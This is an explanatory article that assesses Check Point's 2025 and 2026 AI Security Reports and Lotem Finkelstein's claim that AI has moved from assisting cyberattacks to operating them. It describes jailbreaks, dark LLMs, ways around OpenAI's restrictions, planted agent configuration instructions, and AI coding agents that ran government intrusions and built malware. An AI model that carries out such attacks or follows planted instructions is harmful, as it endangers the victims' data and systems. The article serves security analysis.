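# Lotem Finkelstein and Check Point's AI Security Reports on AI-enabled cybercrime

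## Who Lotem Finkelstein is and what the two reports argue

Lotem Finkelstein is an Israeli security researcher who heads Check Point Research, the research arm of the security company Check Point Software Technologies. He signs the introductions to the company's annual reports on AI and cybercrime, *AI Security Report 2025* (30 April 2025) and *AI Security Report 2026* (14 July 2026). Both deal largely with how criminals and state-backed hackers use generative AI, software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. In the 2025 report, AI mostly helps people who are already running scams or writing malware (malicious software). In the 2026 report, Finkelstein writes that AI has begun to carry out parts of attacks itself.

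Finkelstein signed only the introductions. The chapters carry the name of Check Point Research, and unsigned posts on the company's website summarise them, sometimes in stronger terms than he uses. He has also made his own statements to the press.

### Career

Finkelstein was a military intelligence officer in the Israel Defense Forces from 2005 to 2012, according to The Org's career profile, *Lotem Finkelstein*. InfoconDB's conference speaker biography, *Lotem Finkelstein*, lists his rank as major. He studied communication systems engineering at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and joined Check Point before finishing his degree. He worked there as a malware analyst, taking malicious programs apart to see what they do, and as a team leader. In 2018 he took over the company's threat intelligence department, which tracks attackers and their campaigns.

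The Org lists him as a director at Check Point since March 2015, but it also lists three lower posts there, and he was still a university teaching assistant in 2016, so March 2015 is more likely the month he joined. SecurityInformed's *Lotem Finkelsteen*, which uses a spelling found in older press coverage, gives his title as Group Manager of Threat Intelligence. The news items beside it cover an apparently Iranian surveillance operation that lasted six years and the rush to attack newly disclosed vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers. So he came to AI from tracking hackers, and the reports reflect that background, with a lot on who uses the tools and for what, and rather little on how the models work.

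Finkelstein signed the 2025 report as Director of Check Point Research. Check Point (2026) called him VP of Research in a late January 2026 press statement, and he signed the July introduction as Vice President.

### Check Point's business

Check Point says it sells security products to more than 100,000 organisations. The company was founded in 1993. In *Check Point Returns to Its Roots*, an article in the Israeli trade press, Yaniv Halperin (2026) recalls that its first product, launched a year later, was a firewall, which controls what traffic can enter and leave a network. Check Point now also sells products that protect cloud services, email and employees' devices.

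AI has become part of Check Point's sales effort. On 30 July 2026, sixteen days after the second report, the company announced alongside its quarterly results that it would offer AI security directly through the firewall. Halperin read the results as stagnation, or stability, in revenue and profit per share. Shiri Habib-Valdhorn (2026), in *Mixed Results for Check Point*, reported revenue of $674 million and weak product sales. In November the company appointed a new head of marketing, who is to emphasize AI security, according to People and Computers's *Rafi Krechmer Named Check Point's Marketing Chief* (2026).

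Check Point Research is part of that business. Its analysts dissect malware, investigate break-ins, read criminal forums and publish much of what they find. Their findings also go into ThreatCloud AI, the threat database that the company's products use, along with data from 150,000 connected networks and millions of devices.

The 2025 edition ends with a chapter on those products, including GenAI Protect, which monitors what employees send to AI services and stops sensitive material from leaving, and Infinity AI Copilot, an assistant for security administrators. The 2026 edition has a similar chapter with some newer product names, followed by recommendations for chief information security officers by Fred Streefland, who holds such a post at Check Point. He tells his peers they can succeed with "the insights of this report and the suggested Check Point products".

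A vendor with sensors in that many networks sees things that outside academics do not, which is a good reason to read its reports. But readers cannot check how it decides which cases to feature, how sensitive a message must be to count as dangerous, or how many incidents make a trend, and in each case the more alarming choice also helps sales. Some findings are less alarming, and they deserve more trust because Check Point gains little from them. In 2024 the researchers examined a claim by the makers of Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords, that it used AI to recognise text. They found traditional machine learning of the sort long common in text recognition, and the 2025 edition repeats that finding. In 2026 they reported that criminals' talk of running AI models on their own machines had mostly come to nothing.

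### What the two editions contain

The 2025 edition has five chapters. The longest, on threats, introduces most of the subject's terms. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to write prose and code on request. Its makers give it safety rules, and jailbreaking it means getting answers that those rules forbid. Criminals who do not want to jailbreak a model themselves can buy a dark LLM, a chatbot that its sellers advertise as unrestricted. It is usually a jailbroken commercial model or an altered open one. Criminals can also take over someone else's AI account, for instance with an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, session data and other credentials from an infected computer.

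The threats chapter then covers deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for a real person, and the use of AI to write malware. This includes ransomware, which locks a victim's files, often after copying them, so that the attacker can demand payment. The chapter ends with the poisoning of AI systems. In one form, retrieval poisoning, someone puts false material online so that chatbots find and repeat it when they search the web.

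The next chapter is about defenders, and much of it covers what security researchers can do with agentic frameworks, software that lets a language model use tools and carry out a series of steps with little human direction. In one example, a researcher asks a model to download a router's internal software, pick out the programs that face the network and repeatedly test one of them for flaws while the researcher does other work. Check Point's researchers discussed this technology mainly as a tool for defenders in 2025, but a year later they based much of their case about attackers on the same kind of software.

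A chapter on companies' own use of AI comes before the product pages. It relies on telemetry, the usage and detection data that a security company collects from its customers' systems. Check Point calls a message to an AI service a high-risk prompt when it judges, by a threshold it sets itself, that the message is likely to leak sensitive data. The chapter also warns of shadow AI, which is employees' use of AI tools at work without their employer's approval.

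The 2026 edition has seven chapters, four of which present the findings. One of the four is new and covers attacks against AI systems, in which an intruder hides instructions in material that a model will read, or tampers with a configuration file that an AI coding agent relies on. These attacks follow from the spread of AI inside companies, because an agent that can read files and run commands on an employee's behalf gives attackers a reason to target it. The other three chapters continue subjects from 2025: attacks that use AI, faked identities and company data. The researchers' own use of AI no longer has its own chapter.

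Finkelstein describes the basis of the 2026 edition as "Check Point Research incidents, telemetry, and original case studies", but the attack chapter also draws on other people's work. On the abuse of commercial models, Check Point Research acknowledges that "Much of what we know comes from the AI companies themselves". Its account of Bissa Scanner, a campaign that stole AI logins from more than 30,000 exposed files, links to an investigation by a separate group, The DFIR Report. When Finkelstein writes "we documented", readers have to check who documented each case.

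### From "force multiplier" to "operator"

In the launch statement that Check Point (2025) issued at the RSA security conference in San Francisco in April 2025, Finkelstein said the "swift adoption of AI by cyber criminals" was "already reshaping the threat landscape". He predicted that the next step would be digital twins, "AI-driven replicas capable of mimicking human thought and behaviour" as well as a face and a voice. He said they were "just around the corner" but gave no date and no test for when one had arrived.

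He made no such forecast in the report's introduction, where he wrote that AI threats were "no longer theoretical" and that adopting AI "enhances efficiency, scale, and impact" for threat actors as well as businesses. Later in the report, his team more cautiously described AI-developed malware as still "in the early stages of development".

By January 2026 he was arguing that "AI is changing the mechanics of cyber attacks, not just their volume." In the same Check Point statement, he said attackers were moving from manual work to higher levels of automation, "with early signs of autonomous techniques emerging". That week, the company summarised its general threat report for the year in a post, Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), which headed its section on AI "AI as a Force Multiplier Across Cyber Attacks". In military use, a force multiplier makes existing fighters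 more effective, but they still do the fighting.

Six months later Finkelstein set that phrase aside. His July introduction bears the title "When AI Stopped Assisting and Started Operating". A year earlier, he writes, "we described AI as a force multiplier", something that made known techniques faster, cheaper and easier to get hold of. (The phrase is not in his 2025 introduction, though it is a fair summary of it.) Now AI "has crossed into the live attack chain", the sequence of steps from first entry to theft or damage. He offers several grounds for this:

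- In some intrusions, AI ran the exploitation work with little human direction and issued thousands of commands over dozens of sessions.
- A single developer produced malware in under a week that Check Point's analysts at first took for months of work by a team. This is VoidLink, an attack framework from early 2026.
- Criminal groups broke into government agencies with AI as "the primary operator rather than a background assistant".

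The VoidLink case fits poorly with the others because it shows AI greatly speeding up the writing of an attack tool, and AI is still acting as a force multiplier there. The evidence for the claim that AI operates attacks comes from the intrusions.

"Operator" could mean that an AI system picks a target, plans the break-in and carries it out, or that it does the hands-on work in a break-in that a person chose and set up. Finkelstein's phrase "minimal human direction" implies that a person is still involved. In the breach of Mexican government agencies that his team describes, a human attacker pasted hacking instructions into a configuration file, and the coding agent then followed them in every later session. According to the attack chapter, the techniques are "mostly familiar", and what has changed is the time, cost and expertise they take. On the second reading, the 2026 thesis is narrower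 than its title suggests, because people still start the attacks and AI has taken over much of the work that follows.

The company's unsigned summary post of 14 July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), is blunter about AI: "Where it once helped attackers prepare, it now runs the operation." The post includes none of Finkelstein's qualifications about human direction.

Finkelstein writes in his introduction that, in most of the cases, AI's role came to light because the attackers made mistakes or because the AI provider was monitoring them. The victims' own defenses did not detect it. He implies that there are probably more such attacks than anyone has counted. But cases found in these ways cannot show what share of attacks AI now runs, and he gives no such share. The introduction supports the claim that such attacks have happened several times much better than it supports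 the claim that cybercrime in general has changed.

Boaz Dolev, founder and head of the Israeli security company ClearSky, has come to a similar view. In October 2026 he warned that AI was gradually becoming the operator of large parts of an attack, according to Yossi Hatoni's *AI Has Gone from Attack Tool to Independent Operator* (2026). Dolev's "gradually" is closer to Finkelstein's January wording than to his July wording. His agreement is weak confirmation because he too runs a security company.

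### Reception of the 2025 report

Some outlets reprinted Check Point's launch statement in full. KBI.Media did so on 1 May 2025, including both of Finkelstein's quotations and an invitation to download the report. Such reprints spread the statement's claims without testing them, along with its simplifications. The statement presents the Russian disinformation network Pravda as a case of manipulated training data, but the report uses it to illustrate retrieval poisoning, which works through web searches and requires no access to training data. The statement also describes WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, as "custom-built", while the report describes it as a jailbroken ChatGPT.

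Independent assessments are easier to find for single claims than for the report as a whole, partly because some of the claims came from outside sources. For example, the figure for how often chatbots repeated Pravda's stories comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Such outside support does not show whether the findings based on Check Point's own data are accurate.

### Four kinds of evidence

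Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025), a post published the day the 2025 report launched, lists the dark web, the company's GenAI Protect platform and its own researchers' experience among its sources. Across the two reports, there are four kinds of evidence about threats. Criminal forums and leaked chats show what criminals want, what they pay and what they think of the tools, but sellers exaggerate and buyers boast. Analysis of malware and intrusions gives more direct evidence of what attackers did, but a program written with AI's help usually contains no AI, so analysts often need a leaked document or a careless mistake to prove that AI was used. Reported frauds and outside studies add evidence from victims, police and researchers with no product to sell, although a victim who heard a familiar voice on the phone may never learn what software produced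 it. Only customer telemetry provides regular, large-scale counts, but these counts cover organisations that buy from Check Point and are sorted by Check Point's own labels.

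## What criminals say and sell: ChatGPT misuse and dark LLMs

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Check Point's researchers soon used it to write the parts of a complete attack, from a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into opening a file or giving up a password) to code for controlling the victim's computer. On 6 January 2023, Check Point Research published *OPWNAI*, an unsigned post about whether any criminals were doing the same, based mainly on three threads from hacking forums.

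### Three forum threads

The earliest example dates from 21 December 2022, when a user called USDoD posted a Python script and said it was the first he had written. When another member remarked that it looked like OpenAI's code, he agreed that OpenAI had helped him. The researchers found a jumble of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files, and said someone could turn the script into ransomware after fixing its errors. They judged that USDoD was not a developer, though he had a good reputation on the forum and sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies.

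On 29 December a second user described using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published research, and shared a simple infostealer. The researchers also analysed this script and confirmed that it did what he said. It looked for 12 common types of file, copied and compressed them, and sent them out unencrypted, so third parties might also intercept them. He also posted a short program that secretly downloads and runs a common remote-login tool. Others could alter it to fetch malware. Unlike USDoD, he had some skill, having already shared attack scripts and pirated copies of an Android spying program. The researchers thought he wanted to show less skilled criminals what they could do with ChatGPT.

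The third thread, from New Year's Eve, was about building a dark web marketplace with ChatGPT. The code in the thread looked up cryptocurrency prices. The researchers do not mention any test of the code or rate its author's skill.

The researchers wrote that some of these cases clearly showed that many criminals using OpenAI's tools "have no development skills at all", but only USDoD fits that description. They could read a script to see what it did, but they relied on what the posters said and showed to judge ChatGPT's part in writing it. They concluded more cautiously that it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite tool of the dark web.

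Three weeks later, *I, Chatbot* (2023), by another security company, Recorded Future, counted about 1,582 references on criminal forums to ChatGPT code that could serve as malware or help in making it. Most of the posts were speculation, and much of the code resembled publicly available material, which most antivirus products would probably catch. But the company's analysts could reproduce malicious code from the forums with little experience of ChatGPT, and they agreed with Check Point that ChatGPT made malware easier for beginners to create. They also noticed that USDoD and the infostealer thread's author were using articles by Check Point and others to raise their standing on the forum, so press attention had become a reason to post about AI.

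### Ways around OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and by mid-January 2023 Russian-speaking forum users were discussing how to get past its checks on location, payment cards and phone numbers. Check Point's *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI’s Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT* shows three screenshots of these discussions. Check Point believed that these users were most likely trying to use ChatGPT in their daily criminal work, but the screenshots don't prove this, since ordinary Russians wanted access too.

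Sergey Shykevich presented this finding for Check Point as its threat intelligence group manager, a title Finkelstein had held earlier. In B2B Cyber Security's *Russische Hacker wollen ChatGPT für Angriffe nutzen*, Shykevich said he did not expect the technology to upend the threat landscape in the short term. He expected more mass-produced malware and, above all, better phishing emails, but thought deeper changes in how hackers build their attacks would come only over the long term.

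In February the researchers found criminals avoiding ChatGPT's website and using OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model. The website blocked a request for a phishing email in a bank's name, but the API had "very few if any anti-abuse measures", according to Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content* (2023). One forum user had connected the API to a bot on the messaging app Telegram and was selling access to it. The first 20 queries were free, and every 100 after that cost $5.50. Another criminal was advertising a basic script for the same purpose.

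The researchers tested the Telegram bot instead of relying on its advert. They had it write a bank phishing email and a script for uploading PDF files to a server, according to CPS-VO's *Cybercriminals Bypass OpenAI's Restrictions on Malicious Use*. This makes the bot one of the best-supported early findings, although the test doesn't show how many people paid for it. Shykevich was again the spokesman in NCN Online's *Cybercriminals Turn to Telegram Bots to Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions*.

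### Stolen accounts

Criminals could hide their identity from OpenAI by using someone else's ChatGPT account. Check Point's *New ChatGPT4.0 Concerns*, from April 2023, reports that trade in stolen premium accounts had been growing since March. Sellers offered settings for a program that tries leaked email addresses and passwords on OpenAI's login page, at 50 to 200 attempts a minute, which works because people reuse passwords. One advertiser sold a "lifetime" premium subscription for $59.99 when OpenAI charged $20 a month, and the researchers assumed that he paid with stolen cards. Anyone using a stolen account could also see the owner's recent questions, which might include company secrets.

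Shykevich also spoke publicly about this finding, in GDN Online's *ChatGPT40 enters market for stolen premium accounts*. Finkelstein's name appears with the 2025 report, whose introduction lists "the jailbreaking and weaponization of LLMs" among its subjects.

By then Check Point Research was calling the market in stolen AI accounts "thriving". It reproduced a forum post that gave away the logins to 400 ChatGPT accounts. Password guessing from old leaks was still the most common way to steal accounts, along with phishing and infostealers. In 2026 Check Point Research added that thieves were collecting AI logins in bulk from configuration files that developers had left exposed online. AI accounts were the most common type of credential stolen in the Bissa Scanner campaign. Buyers of stolen accounts save money, and their activity appears to come from the account's real owner.

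### The chatbots on sale in 2025

The 2025 report names WormGPT, FraudGPT, GhostGPT and HackerGPT as examples of dark LLMs. The ransomware group FunkSec also promoted its own chatbot. The report's pages on dark LLMs are largely adverts, including a Telegram channel for WormGPT and a list of HackerGPT's supposed abilities. They don't describe any test of either product. An advert shows that someone is offering a service, but not that it works or even exists. For example, HackerGPT Lite looks like an AI tool, but the researchers suspected it was a phishing site set up to catch criminals.

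The report states that WormGPT, the best-known of these products, "was created by jailbreaking ChatGPT". This is almost certainly wrong for the original WormGPT of 2023. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had run on GPT-J 6B, an open model, since its launch. He told a prospective buyer the same thing in a July 2023 forum thread, reproduced in SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), and said he had added training data focused on malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also names GPT-J as the underlying model.

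These accounts all seem to come from the maker's own claims. Still, a seller inventing an origin for his product would probably have picked something more impressive than a model from 2021. In *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro doubted nearly all of WormGPT's rivals but thought WormGPT was most likely the one real custom model on Hack Forums, where its maker sold it.

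The mistake is easy to understand, because others took over the WormGPT brand after its maker closed it on 8 August 2023, complaining of media attention. Cato Networks, another security company, examined two later versions, from October 2024 and February 2025. According to SOCRadar, one ran on the model Mixtral and the other on Grok, with instructions to ignore its safety rules. The 2025 report also shows a forum post titled "Convert ChatGPT to WormGPT". The report's description may therefore fit some of the imitations, while the term "custom-built" in Check Point's launch statement fits the original.

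The original does not seem to have been very powerful. Its maker told Krebs on Security that it was no different from other uncensored models "or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", and that roughly 200 customers had paid for it.

### The sceptics of 2023

Trend Micro's researchers asked whether generative AI had disrupted the criminal underground as it had the software industry, and answered "No." They found a Telegram channel that offered FraudGPT for $90 a month, DarkBARD for $100 and DarkBERT for $110, but the offers had disappeared by August 2023. For FraudGPT they could find only promotional material and demonstration videos. They argued that even one custom model would take a team months to develop, so one group was unlikely to have made several at once. They had not tested the products either, but guessed that these services passed customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through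 stolen accounts.

Sancho and Ciancaglini were also more careful than Check Point about adverts. In April 2023, the developer of the spam-sending program GoMailPro announced that the program now used ChatGPT to draft messages. Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that the developer had "allegedly" added ChatGPT, while Check Point's 2025 report states it as fact.

Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, also from 2023, covers four forums. Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Many of the AI posts offered stolen ChatGPT accounts or shared jailbreaks that were already public. The few pieces of AI-written malware were neither new nor sophisticated. Users of the two Russian-language forums, which attract more professional criminals, mostly discussed what AI might do one day, while less skilled users elsewhere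 posted code. Several people called WormGPT and FraudGPT scams.

This puts the posts of early 2023 in proportion without contradicting them. Check Point picked out the threads where something had happened, while Sophos looked at how much else was on the forums. Trend Micro's researchers even agreed that AI had made it far easier to become a cybercriminal. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so neither study can show how useful AI is to criminals now.

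### Check Point's revision in 2026

The second report is much closer to the sceptics' view. Check Point Research ranks three ways criminals get access to AI. Abusing commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, through their own accounts or stolen ones, "remains the most common route in practice". Running an open model on their own machines is "more aspirational than practical". Dark LLMs "peaked and then declined" because criminals found them technically weak. The remaining customers were mostly people with little skill.

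The report dates this rise and fall to the past year, but forum users were already calling the products scams in the summer of 2023. The security company Rapid7 wrote in 2026 that the market is becoming more organised, with subscriptions increasingly common in the mid-priced range, though it called the market "unstable and hype-driven". It agrees that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often still the default at the cheap end.

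The report says the low point for dark LLMs came when WormGPT "itself was breached", exposing the payment details of more than 19,000 paying customers. The source it links to, SOCRadar, reports that in February 2026 a forum user claimed to have published the customer database of wormgpt.ai, a public website with no verifiable connection to the 2023 developer. The post mentioned 19,000 users and listed payment data among the records, but that does not mean all of them had paid. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, thought the sample plausible, but that wormgpt.ai's operators had not confirmed the leak. Check Point Research presented a forum user's claim about an imitation as an established breach of the original WormGPT.

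SOCRadar's researchers also bought a subscription from one of the sites using the WormGPT name, which few others had done. They paid in cryptocurrency and had access within an hour. The bot wrote a keylogger (a program that records what someone types), a working imitation of Google's login page and ransomware that hardly functioned. The researchers called the experience "mediocre at best". That supports Check Point's low opinion of dark LLMs, though many fraudsters need only a fake login page.

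The two companies disagree about self-hosted models. SOCRadar says the more significant shift is towards open models on criminals' own machines. Check Point Research says that attackers who tried this complained of more mistakes and expensive hardware, and that most went back to commercial tools. Its ranking relies on reports from AI companies, which can monitor their own customers but not people who run models themselves. The ranking may also be out of date. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models, though such models can also run on rented services.

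### The Gentlemen's private chats

The report's main example is The Gentlemen, a group that sells ransomware as a service. Its administrator builds and maintains the software, and partners carry out the attacks and keep 90% of each ransom. On 4 May 2026, the administrator acknowledged a leak of the group's internal data. Check Point Research obtained part of the leaked data, including conversations among nine accounts, and analyses it in *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026).

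Criminals have less reason to exaggerate to their accomplices than to customers or to a forum where they want to build a reputation. Private chats can also show what a group tried and gave up, which people don't usually advertise. But the researchers had about 44 megabytes of what appeared to be 16 gigabytes, and the person who released those files was trying to sell the rest for $10,000. The chats also come from one group, whose members may boast to each other too.

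The administrator, known as zeta88, told the others that he had built the ransomware business's control panel in three days, using AI to write code. He added that people still had to understand the work and correct what the AI produced. For coding and technical questions, he preferred Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. He also told partners to ask an AI how a common firewall worked instead of asking in the group's channel.

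The chats don't show the group carrying out its larger plans. Members discussed running an uncensored model on their own equipment to sort through stolen data. One member, Protagor, wrote, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), a separate analysis by the cyber intelligence company KELA, describes a somewhat more concrete version of the idea. Protagor had suggested renting processors and using Qwen to search hundreds of gigabytes of victims' files for ways into their systems. Neither company reports that anyone did it.

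The annual report simplifies this case in ways that suit its argument. It calls The Gentlemen "an ordinary, mid-tier criminal group", but the researchers' own post ranks it second in the world by published victims, with about 332 in the first months of 2026. KELA also ranks it second, with 10% of all claimed victims. The report says the group's real question was which commercial tool had the weakest safety rules, but according to Check Point Research, zeta88 chose his models because he found them the most effective. Another member, qbit, did recommend a version of Qwen with "Absolutely no restrictions", but KELA identifies it as an altered open model, so it is not a commercial tool.

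Check Point goes further in a shorter summary on its blog, writing that the group uses AI coding assistants "to accelerate ransomware development". The researchers link only one finished product, the control panel, to AI, and they do not show that AI wrote the program that encrypts victims' files. They describe the attacks as a "human-operated ransomware playbook", in which members break in through exposed firewalls and remote-access devices or with bought passwords, switch off security software, copy the data and then lock the network.

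## What analysis of malware and attacks shows: FunkSec, HexStrike AI and VoidLink

The main malware case in the 2025 report is FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024. Check Point Research called it the leading ransomware group of December 2024 because it named more than 85 victims on its website, more than any other group that month. Ransomware groups run such sites to shame victims into paying. Few victims announce an attack themselves, so security companies count the names on these sites, and the ranking is therefore based on attacks the groups claim to have carried out.

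### FunkSec's claims and its code

The original post, Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), gives good reasons to doubt those claims. Hacktivists, who hack for political causes, had already leaked some of the data on the site. The ransoms were unusually low, sometimes $10,000. A member who promoted the group on forums had asked there what hackers do with leaked data. The Record's *FunkSec ransomware using AI malware* reports that none of the listed victims, which included a travel booking company and a seller of household appliances, had publicly confirmed an attack.

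The evidence that FunkSec used AI is better, though all of it is indirect:

- The comments in its scripts were in perfect English, while members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The source code of the ransomware showed a similar pattern.
- New versions appeared days apart, although the author seemed inexperienced.
- In a Telegram chat, the group's leader said he used AI to develop malware. The group distinguished "coders", who can write code themselves, from "developers", who depend on AI.
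- The group published messages linking its ransomware to AI. The researchers suspected that it had simply shown the finished code to an AI tool and posted the reply, so these messages are weak evidence.

The researchers concluded that AI had "likely" helped. The program was clumsy and called the same functions repeatedly, including five calls to the one that encrypts a folder and everything inside it. But it worked, and only three antivirus engines flagged one version when it was first uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many such engines. AI seems to have helped a beginner produce usable ransomware, but nothing in the analysis suggests that it was a new kind of ransomware.

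In the 2025 report, Check Point Research leaves out most of these doubts and writes that FunkSec's leader "publicly admitted that at least 20% of their operations are AI-powered." Nobody can check his figure, and it is unclear whether he meant 20% of the code, the working time or the attacks. "Admitted" is also an odd word for a claim by someone whose group wanted attention and was promoting its own chatbot.

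Rhadamanthys shows why such claims need checking. The researchers examined the AI feature advertised for this password stealer and found older text-recognition technology. They couldn't check FunkSec the same way, because any AI would have been used to write the program and wouldn't be a feature of it, so they had to rely on comments and chats.

In 2025 Check Point Research thought criminals had made more progress using AI to sort stolen data than to write malware. The infostealer LummaC2 used AI in its control panel to tell real victims from security companies' automated analysis systems. A seller called Gabbers Shop claimed to use AI to clean up databases of stolen logins, though the evidence for this is an advert.

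### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security tools. The tester states a goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses and runs the tools.

On 26 August 2025 the software company Citrix disclosed three vulnerabilities in NetScaler, equipment that manages companies' network traffic and remote access. One was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were exploiting it before a fix was available. Within 12 hours, according to Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025), forum users were discussing HexStrike AI as a way to find and attack vulnerable devices. One user claimed success in a Russian-language post. Others offered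 to sell lists of apparently vulnerable devices that they said they had found with the tool. Users also claimed that it cut exploitation time from days to under ten minutes.

Check Point Research confirmed none of these attacks. It relied on forum screenshots and an analysis of HexStrike AI's code, named no victim, and reported no trace of the tool on a hacked device. It mentioned real break-ins through one of the Citrix flaws but did not connect them to HexStrike AI. The lists of devices are believable, since scanning is one of the tool's functions, but finding a vulnerable device is much easier than breaking into it.

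The post is cautious in places, where the skill barrier "seems to have collapsed" and criminals' use of the tool "has been claimed", but by the end it states without qualification that HexStrike AI "is already being applied against active zero days." Other outlets went further. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) opens by stating that cybercriminals had used the tool to exploit the flaws. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records "real-world security breaches". A count of incidents based on that database will therefore include breaches that were only claimed on forums.

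SC Media names Amit Weigman, an AI expert at Check Point, as the author of the company's post, so the wording is not Finkelstein's. It also quotes a reply from HexStrike AI's makers, who said they had built the framework "to empower defenders, red teams, and researchers".

Better evidence of misuse came eight months later, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese state-linked actor who had deployed HexStrike AI and a similar framework against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The software switched between reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning and helped find and verify vulnerabilities. Google's analysts do not report that the actor breached either target. Check Point was right that attackers would adopt HexStrike AI, but this later use does not confirm the forum claims of August 2025.

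### VoidLink

In December 2025, Check Point's researchers found a few unfamiliar samples of malware for Linux, the operating system that runs most cloud servers. They belonged to VoidLink, a command-and-control framework (software for managing infected computers remotely). VoidLink could hide deep in the operating system and had more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. The first analysis, Check Point Research's *VoidLink The Cloud-Native Malware Framework*, attributed it to Chinese-affiliated developers who were highly skilled in several programming languages.

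The developer had left a server directory open to the internet. It contained source code, test results and detailed plans in Chinese for three teams, with a 30-week schedule. These files at first seemed to confirm that an organisation was behind the malware, but the researchers had seen VoidLink growing far faster than the schedule allowed.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reconstructs the developer's method from files that TRAE, a commercial AI coding tool, creates automatically. The developer had apparently copied these files, which contained parts of the instructions to the model, to the server along with the code. The developer gave the model a rough design and a small body of existing code, which the model turned into an architecture, coding rules and a work plan for three imaginary teams. An AI agent then wrote the software stage by stage, following the plan. The earliest plan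 is dated 27 November 2025, and a test report of 4 December records a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

To check this account, the researchers compared the recovered code with the coding rules and found a very close match. They also gave the plans to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The AI's role is therefore much better documented for VoidLink than for FunkSec's ransomware. It is less certain that one person directed the work, which the researchers call "likely". That person was skilled, and this way of working still required them to test the results, refine the plans and fit the parts together.

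Check Point's public summary, *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware*, states that VoidLink "was not deployed against victims or used in active attacks". Talos, the research team of the network company Cisco, later reported several victims between September 2025 and January 2026, mostly technology companies and some in financial services. Talos could not rule out that the activity was an authorised security exercise, partly because VoidLink logs every operator's actions, which criminals rarely want.

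The dates also suggest that the work done in "under a week" was a rewrite. Talos believes that the victims it found had version 1.0 and that Check Point's documents describe version 2.0. If so, somebody had a usable VoidLink at least two months before that week began. A week is still very fast for 88,000 lines of working code. But Finkelstein's introduction and the case study in the July 2026 report both repeat the "under a week" figure without mentioning an earlier version.

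VoidLink justifies revising the 2025 report's assessment that AI-developed malware was still at an early stage. FunkSec's author used AI to make up for missing skill, while VoidLink's developer used it to do the work of a team. The 2026 report adds shorter examples, including a Pakistan-linked group that mass-produced disposable malware with AI. Check Point Research concludes that AI's role in writing malware has gone "from experimental to operational". The examples support that conclusion for some capable attackers, but not the stronger claim that AI carries out attacks. Talos saw no sign of AI tools in the VoidLink intrusions themselves.

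### Does AI now operate attacks?

Most of the evidence for Finkelstein's "operator" comes from two intrusions. The first is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and linked to China. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. Anthropic was well placed to judge this because it could see the attackers' sessions. But it published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same attackers in their own networks. Check Point Research itself notes that this limited independent verification.

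In the second case, one financially motivated attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and exposed about 400 million records. Gambit Security reconstructed the attack from the attacker's servers. The attacker typed 1,088 instructions, and AI carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The attacker used Claude Code for the break-ins and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to analyse the stolen data and produce further instructions for Claude.

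That is about five commands for each instruction, and 32 instructions in an average session. AI did most of the typing and probably made many small technical decisions, but a person who gives 32 instructions a session is directing the work quite closely. Finkelstein's phrase "minimal human direction" doesn't fit these numbers well. It fits the espionage campaign better, though the outside evidence there is weaker.

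His introduction may also count the Mexican breach twice. He mentions intrusions with "thousands of commands across dozens of sessions", which matches the Mexican figures, and then lists breaches of government agencies as further evidence. He attributes those breaches to "criminal groups", while the case study describes a single operator.

AI's role varies in the report's other examples. In the Bissa Scanner campaign, AI helped the attacker read and improve his software and pick out valuable victims, but stayed "one step back from exploitation". In another incident, an autonomous agent moved through a network after the initial break-in and copied a database in less than an hour. EvilTokens, a phishing service for criminals, has AI built in, so buyers need no skill with it. After a victim's login is stolen, the service's models search the mailbox for financial details and draft a scam email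 in the victim's style.

Some malware also queries an AI model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. Check Point Research calls two earlier examples, LAMEHUG and PromptLock, closer to proofs of concept than to tools in wide use.

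These cases show that AI can do the hands-on work of a serious intrusion and that both spies and criminals have used it that way. In the cases described in enough detail to tell, a person still chose the target and started the attack.

### The detection problem

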